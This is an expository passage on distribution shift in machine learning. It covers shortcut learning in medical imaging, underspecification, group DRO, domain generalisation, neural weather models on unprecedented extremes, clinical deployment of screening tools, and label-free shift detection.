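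The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images also lost performance when tested on images from the original sources. The positive and negative Valencia images came from the same region, but from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

To find out which image features the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually changed the odds much less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

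They tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in the label's meaning were not the main cause.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back, in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both hospitals, a detector that uses sex will appear to transfer well. They concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they measured only the performance lost at the new hospital, not how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

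Zech and colleagues describe a related problem in detecting collapsed lungs. Many NIH images of this condition show the chest tube used to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. Because the treatment is standard, the network could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Fifty networks and one test score

In the example of hospitals A and B, the shortcut improves the test score, so any well-trained network should learn it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may use different features, and the test score can't be used to choose between them.

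The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 50 copies of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the standard deviation in percentage points. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
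| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average gets about 28% more images right than a copy one standard deviation below it. Ordinary accuracy did little to predict which copy would be better. This is compatible with the straight line that Miller and colleagues found across thousands of varied models, because all 50 copies sit at almost the same point along it.

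A simple example shows how a test can hide both bias and variance. Suppose the outcome equals a feature u, and a second feature v always has the same value as u in the training distribution. Every model of the form

a·u + (1 − a)·v

then predicts perfectly there, whatever the value of a. Suppose the random seed determines a, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In deployment, let u and v be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error of one model is 2(1 − a)². Averaged over seeds this is 0.68, made up of a squared bias of 2 × 0.5² = 0.50 and a variance of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. A held-out test from the training distribution would have reported zero for both.

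Averaging the predictions of many such models removes the variance but not the bias. A small weight-decay penalty does the same, because the smallest weights that fit the data are equal for the two features. Neither method can identify u as the right feature, since nothing in the training data distinguishes it from v.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random weights at the start of the last training stage. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images did not fully explain the difference. Two of the networks gave equally accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of their probabilities clearly differed for the new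 type. Copies of a skin-disease classifier also differed in accuracy on some skin types, but this evidence was weaker because chance could account for most of the variation.

### Training for the worst group

If developers know which shortcut a network might take, they can label it in the training data and train the network not to rely on it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds for this purpose by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

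Bird type and background together define four groups. Those 56 images contribute little to the average loss that ordinary training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the average loss of the group where it was currently highest, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Regularisation | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
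|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | Ordinary | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted every training image, including all 56 rare ones. The generalisation gap was small on average but large for the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group score by 17 points on Waterbirds, but made no difference in the experiment on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where both methods scored 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues' statement that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting is therefore true only of the hair-colour experiment.

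Strong regularisation alone greatly worsened results for the worst group. It stopped the network from fitting every image, and under ordinary training the rarest images were the first it failed to fit. Combined with group DRO, regularisation prevented memorisation while the objective protected accuracy on the rare group. Regularisation had only a small effect on average accuracy, as in the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, so average accuracy alone would have given no reason to use more of it.

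Small groups still had larger generalisation gaps, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. Training then gives small groups more weight. With strong weight decay, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

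### Why weights stop mattering

A simpler remedy is to give examples from rare groups more weight in the training objective. This does little once a network fits every example, because every error is then zero and so is their weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose 95 examples have a target of 1 and five have a target of −1. A model that must predict one number for all of them minimises its squared error at 0.9, and weighting the two groups equally moves that prediction to 0. A model that can predict a separate number for each group fits both exactly, so it predicts 1 and −1 under any positive weights.

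The logarithmic loss never reaches zero, but the result is similar. For a linear classifier that can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them, with or without the extra weights. Strong regularisation restores the weights' effect by forcing the model to leave some errors, and the weights influence which ones remain. With regularisation and stopping time tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO.

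*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examined how size affects the errors of reweighted models. On the hair-colour task, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though average error fell with size. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, which fits DeGrave and colleagues' finding that simpler COVID-19 detectors transferred no better than more complex ones.

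Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. In the linear model they analyse, each memorised example adds a similar amount to the sum of squared weights, and training approaches the solution with the smallest sum. Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird pictures have the usual background and 50 do not, and the bird itself is hard to identify in 15% of pictures. A classifier that relies on the background must memorise 50 pictures, and one that relies on the bird must memorise 150. The same preference for small weights that made some overfitting benign in linear regression therefore favours relying on the background here.

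Discarding most of the common pictures reverses the comparison. If 50 pictures with the usual background are kept with the 50 others, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 of the 100, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise about 15. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on the hair-colour task by keeping an equal number of pictures from each group, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network, which was trained on all the data.

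In the simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups were small enough and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the real signal. Large models did best when the groups were equal in size, so overparameterisation is harmful only with particular data.

All these methods require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training set. At Mount Sinai, nobody had noticed the reversed colours before training. The methods cannot work on the COVID-19 collections, because no positive images came from the source of the negative ones. Janizek said in a University of Washington news article that techniques for weaker associations fail when the outcome and the data source match perfectly.

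### Plain training is hard to beat

Domain generalisation is more ambitious. Its methods train on data from several sources, or domains, and look for patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image collections, using software called DomainBed. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks, with one domain at a time held out for testing.

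The table compares plain training on the pooled data from all the training domains with three other algorithms. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of a network's features across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The last two columns are for Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour is a shortcut whose relation to the label varies between domains. Accuracies are in per cent.

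| Algorithm | All collections, tuned on training domains | All collections, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three tuning methods. CORAL had the best average with ordinary tuning, but its 0.2-point lead is too small to matter.

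In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM beats plain training by almost 12 points when its settings are chosen on labelled images from the test domain, but has no advantage when they are chosen on the training domains. A hospital with enough labelled images of its own to tune a classifier this way could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

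Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of plain training to a larger network than earlier studies had used, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. These methods ordinarily raise accuracy on familiar data, so their success here fits the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. The comparison does not prove that better algorithms are impossible. Some of the tasks, such as recognising cartoons after training on other kinds of picture, may also be unreasonable, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

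*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Most of these methods add a penalty meant to reduce the shift gap, but the penalty can also raise the training error, which may cancel the gain. The paper proposes using the penalty only to choose among models that already minimise the training error, and reports results that support this explanation. This approach suits underspecified problems, where many models minimise the training error, better than cases like hospitals A and B, where avoiding the shortcut lowers accuracy on the training distribution.

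### Broader pretraining and cleaner data

Pretraining on a large and varied collection helps more than most of these algorithms, as it did for CLIP on unusual photographs, but it does not remove underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The copies shared the pretrained weights and differed only in their final training on ImageNet. Their average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. On low-contrast images, their average accuracy was 46.2%, but the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

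Medical researchers have also begun to search their data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the property is a possible shortcut. This method detected shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but in neither property in three collections curated by medical professionals. Passing these tests does not rule out shortcuts in other properties, since one of the three collections, BIMCV, was the source of the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia dataset, where networks learned other shortcuts.

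*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that summarises a large collection of chest X-rays and picks out images for people to check. The paper warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. In the example of hospitals A and B, more images help only if they break the link between the marks and the disease, for instance by including many pneumonia patients from B.

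A classifier can perform worse even on new images from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from its original dataset, which ended in February 2021. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran until January 2022.

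## Weather models asked to forecast storms stronger than any they had seen

The hospital datasets differed in many ways at once, so researchers had to work out afterwards which differences mattered. Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can delete one kind of event from the training data and test a network on it.

Physics-based weather models forecast by solving equations of motion from the current state of the atmosphere. Neural weather models instead learn from past data how one state leads to the next, and forecast several days ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

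In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network can forecast "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none. They used FourCastNet, an early neural weather model. *FourCastNet* (2022), which introduced the model, had shown it forecasting the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Michael in 2018, but the model's training data included other very strong storms.

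### Training without the strongest storms

The pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. Sun and colleagues deleted every atmospheric snapshot with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the 1979–2015 training set, including nearly all cyclones in the top three of the five standard strength categories. They tested on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. A random split into training and test data would not have tested extrapolation, because both parts can contain equally extreme storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

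The researchers trained one group of control networks on all the data and another on a set the same size as the reduced one, which kept every strong storm but dropped other snapshots at random. For each training set, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They ran each network from 51 slightly different initial states per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts.

Both controls forecast the strengthening of the test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The networks trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast pressures below 980 hPa, so their forecasts of the lowest pressures were too high by at least about 10 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the control forecasts fell below 970 hPa, while every forecast from the other networks stayed above 980 hPa for five days. The latter showed a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them indicated an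 error.

When a forecast started from a storm already below 988 hPa, these networks weakened it towards the range in their training data. *WIND* (2026) describes a similar effect in climate experiments, where neural models that start from a warmer world drift back to the climate of their training data. A few of the cyclone forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was unstable and about to break down.

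The smaller training set cannot explain the failure, since networks trained on a control set of the same size did as well as those trained on the full set. Ordinary tests did not reveal the failure, because all three versions had similar errors on global weather, on the paths of the 20 test storms and on the strength of weak cyclones (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting Information*). Sun and colleagues also found that the forecasts broke the physical balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone, but the networks trained on all the data broke it just as badly, so this was probably not the main cause.

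### Storms missing from one ocean

Sun and colleagues also trained networks after removing strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These networks forecast strengthening for every test storm in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. They usually did worse than the networks trained on all the data, although the version without strong Pacific storms matched them on 3 of 13 Pacific cyclones. The networks seem to have learned rules that are partly shared between oceans, even though their inputs contain information about location that could have let them learn separate rules for each.

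Strong storms outside the tropics were less useful. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many such storms with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and the two types differ in how pressure relates to wind. The training set therefore included pressures this low, but not in combination with the winds of a tropical cyclone.

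The experiment covers one architecture and one type of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other neural models to have the same limitation because these models learn in a similar way, but call this speculation.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

Under covariate shift, the standard correction is importance weighting, which Shimodaira analysed in 2000. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

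w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x).

The deployment risk is the sum over inputs of p_deployment(x) times the expected loss at x. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_training(x) turns the sum into an average over the training distribution of w(x) times the loss, where w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x). The step is valid only if p_training(x) is above zero wherever p_deployment(x) is.

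Suppose storms fall into three classes, with a fixed model's average error in each shown below. Extreme storms are rare in one training set and absent from the other.

| Storms | Share in deployment | Average error (hPa) | Training share, extremes rare | Weight | Training share, extremes absent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 2 | 90% | 0.67 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Strong | 30% | 6 | 9.9% | 3.03 | 10% | 3 |
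| Extreme | 10% | 30 | 0.1% | 100 | 0% | undefined |

The average error in deployment is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.0 hPa. The unweighted average is about 2.4 hPa on either training set. If the training set includes a few extreme storms, the weighted average is 6.0 hPa, which matches the deployment error. If it includes none, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.67 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 × 6 = 3.0 hPa, and it would still be 3.0 hPa if the model's error on extreme storms were 100 hPa and the true average 13 hPa.

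Even the successful correction relies heavily on a few storms. Only about ten of the 10,000 training storms are extreme, and they supply half of the weighted total. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight. By this rule, the 10,000 storms are only about as informative as 880 drawn from the deployment distribution.

Weighting the training loss has the same limit, in addition to the weakness already described in networks that fit every example. Sun and colleagues accept that weighted losses can help with rare events in the training set, but write that "this approach will not help with gray swans". No other result in the theory solves this problem. The Ben-David bound still holds, for example, but estimating its λ term requires labelled data from these stronger storms, which nobody has.

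The one-ocean experiment shows that a network can sometimes do better than the formula suggests. Its training data also contained no strong Pacific storms, so their weight is undefined if location is part of x. The formula treats strong Pacific and Atlantic storms as unrelated inputs, but a network that computes strengthening in much the same way everywhere can apply what it learned in one ocean to the other. This depends on the network's inductive bias, which reweighting the data cannot supply.

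Another approach is to add the missing cases to the training set. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating stronger storms with physics-based models, though they warn that inserting these into realistic global weather may be difficult. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until it followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in a weather model, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They list training data among the possible uses. Simulated storms would make p_training(x) positive, but a network trained on them would also learn the simulator's errors.

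### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The maximum for that area in the training data of three neural models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model could succeed here. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or apply what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type at similar latitudes with at least as much rain. Their analyses of the networks and further training on altered data supported translocation and gave no evidence of extrapolation.

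GraphCast and AIFS were not retrained from scratch without those storms because that would have cost too much, so this evidence is weaker than the cyclone experiment's. FuXi's result also shows that having similar storms in the training data is not always enough for an accurate forecast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared neural and physics-based forecasts over many more events. The study counted a value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single event often set records at many neighbouring grid points.

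The neural models were GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, and the physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three neural models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

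The neural models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data for each location. The researchers expected neural models that forecast probabilities to have similar difficulties.

### An ideal forecast can also fail on records

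Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. The neural models tested were trained to minimise squared error, so each forecast estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given the best available information, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast under squared error is 38 °C. On the 16% of such days when the record is broken, the temperature averages 41.05 °C, so this forecast is on average 3.05 °C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, it is on average 4.75 °C too low. Even the ideal forecast therefore has an error that grows with the margin over the record, so such an error is not evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

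This explains the pattern of errors better than it explains the success of HRES. A single run of a perfect simulator is a random draw from the same distribution. On record days, such runs would still average 38 °C, and their squared error would be larger than the ideal forecast's. HRES must therefore have had better information, produced extremes too readily, or gained from the choice of reference data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that changing only the reference dataset can reverse the ranking of models for 2020. However, when Zhang and colleagues checked all the models against the same reference, HRES still performed best.

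A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. The share of forecasts in the ensemble that exceed a record is the predicted probability that the record will be broken. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not), averaged over all cases, so false alarms count as well as misses.

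*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. The first column of figures is for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges in the second column cover different lead times.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records | Heat records above every member |
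|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, neural | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2, neural | 24% | 9–17% |

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts from four neural ensembles up to ten days ahead. The neural ensembles beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew as the margin over the old record increased. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer lead times.

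These results reverse the ranking for record heat, at least for 2022, the only year for which either study covers ensembles. They do not overturn the cyclone experiment, because a local heat record is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, and neither study removed examples from hotter places from the training data. The networks may have learned from them. Wessel and colleagues also defined records by the years to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may already have included temperatures as high as some of those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by including the years to 2021 in their baseline.

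Neural weather models still have trouble forecasting peak winds in cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one neural ensemble, FGN, forecast location better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed closer to the reference.

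### Neural forecasts in daily use

ECMWF and the US weather agency NOAA now run neural models alongside their physics-based ones. ECMWF runs AIFS, which forecast the Dubai rain. Google DeepMind has run WeatherNext Cyclones live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it when preparing their official forecasts.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report that their AI model's average error in cyclone position five days ahead was 230 km in 2023–2024, against 370 km for the ECMWF ensemble. The model's wind-speed forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model. They say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events.

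One study covered extremes in training by adding measurements from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, because global weather data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. Its results are good evidence that a network can forecast strong storms when its training data record their true strength. The test did not separately assess storms stronger than any in training, so it does not show that the network can extrapolate.

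Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, said in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Alet and colleagues also see a continuing role for them. The Hurricane Center averages the wind-speed forecasts of several models. Alet and colleagues combined that average with WeatherNext Cyclones, using weights tuned on earlier storms, and reduced the error by about 6%. At long lead times, the Center's average was more accurate than the neural model alone.

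## Screening tools in clinics, and how failures are noticed

A clinic may never find out how wrong its screening tool is, because doctors rarely re-examine patients the tool has cleared, whereas forecasters learn within days how wrong a weather model was. Researchers discovered the faults of two medical tools only through special studies.

### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in the country's screening programme photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and the results can take ten weeks. Google built a neural network to grade the pictures within minutes.

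Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the network on photographs of 7,517 patients in the Thai programme. The network flagged 96.8% of diseased images (its sensitivity), compared with 73.4% for the programme's graders. It cleared 95.6% of healthy images (its specificity), compared with 98.0% for the graders.

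These figures somewhat overstate accuracy. Specialists had mostly re-examined images on which the network and the graders disagreed, so errors that both made went unnoticed. After an adjustment based on a small random sample of the other images, the network's sensitivity was 86.2% and the graders' was 61.1%. The figures also exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%), which the graders, the network or both had judged too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warn that excluding these images may have inflated the network's performance.

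For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the network at 11 clinics and interviewed them. The network was trained on high-quality scans, and Google had designed it to reject images below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The network rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

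Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected one. The network ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

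Refusing to grade a dark picture is safer than guessing. But when a score is computed only on gradable pictures, the training error, generalisation gap and shift gap don't include the consequences of refusals. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that Google changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

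The network remained accurate when used on patients. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the network had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The 2019 figures for roughly the same degree of disease, counted by image instead of by patient, were 93.6% and 98.2%. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as for disease.

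Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that the trial did not show any benefit to patients' care, which also depends on whether a specialist is available to treat them. Poor pictures also occur outside Thailand. The Hospitalist describes a 2024 study from Philadelphia in which photographs from primary-care clinics were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

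### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

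Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alarm threshold that Wong and colleagues studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It still raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those alarms (12%) were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

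Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before they switch the model on. This only partly answers the criticism, because a different threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and would still be 0.63. Retraining on a hospital's own patients could raise the AUC, and the medical news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had begun to recommend such retraining for a revised version. The revision also adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on orders for antibiotics. Doctors place these orders when they already suspect an infection, so a model that depends on them gives little warning.

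The sepsis model was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, not a deep network. It added up weighted facts about the patient and converted the sum into a probability. Failures of this kind are therefore not limited to deep learning.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A hospital can evaluate its sepsis alarm only after someone has reviewed the patients' records, and early treatment may prevent the outcome the model predicted. Many operators have to judge a model before they have reliable labels, or without ever getting them. They always have the model's inputs, so most monitoring starts with those.

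A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on held-out examples. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the distribution has changed.

A shift detected by a two-sample test doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost without error, so such a test would raise an alarm at nearly every new hospital. Yet their pneumonia network trained on NIH images did not do significantly worse in Indiana. A shift can even reduce error. If the vision model that does worse at night stops receiving night images, its error falls from 3.4% to 2%, but a two-sample test with enough images would still detect the change.

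Tests on inputs also cannot detect a pure concept shift, and in small batches, chance differences can hide other changes.

### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Networks that fit the training data equally well can give different answers on new inputs, as work on underspecification showed. When two of them disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. A rise in disagreement therefore suggests a rise in error, and measuring disagreement doesn't require labelled data.

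Detectron, a method from 2023, retrains copies of a model to keep their answers on the training data but disagree with the original on new inputs. It raises an alarm if the copies disagree with the original more often on the new inputs than on familiar inputs held out from training. The operator must keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid, and retrain networks while the model is in use.

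Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M. For each input, the network's last layer gives a normal distribution over the class scores, instead of a single score per class. The usual prediction averages over this distribution, and random draws from it supply alternative answers. The monitor then works in four steps:

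1. Take a batch of familiar held-out inputs, say 50, and draw many alternative sets of answers for them.
2. For each set, find the share of the 50 answers that differ from the usual predictions, and keep the largest share.
3. Repeat this for many batches, to see how large the figure gets when nothing has changed.
4. In deployment, compute the same figure for 50 new inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the familiar values.

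Even if nothing changes, about one batch in ten causes a false alarm, so a hospital that checks weekly should expect about five false alarms a year.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with older methods on three datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy: records of heart patients from different hospitals, the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues collected, and slides of possible tumours from a hospital absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method raised an alarm, with the batch size in each heading.

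| Method | Heart patients (50) | New CIFAR-10 (50) | Tumour slides (10) | Tumour slides (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, trained classifier | 98 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Two-sample test, deep kernel | 27 | 5 | 42 | 69 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66 | 4 | 16 | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 64 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

On the new CIFAR-10 images, both two-sample tests raised fewer alarms than the 10% expected with no shift. Detectron and D3M detected the shift in most batches of these images. They also usually detected the change of hospital from only ten tumour slides. D3M was less dependable on the heart patients, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

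They also tested a nearly harmless shift, using a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms while other methods raised more. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages, performance clearly fell and every method detected the change.

D3M samples its alternative answers from the network's own probabilities, separately for each input. On average, the share that differ from the network's usual answer equals the probability that the network assigns to all other classes, after a scaling step. The monitor therefore measures something close to the network's uncertainty, and may miss wrong answers to which the network assigns a high probability.

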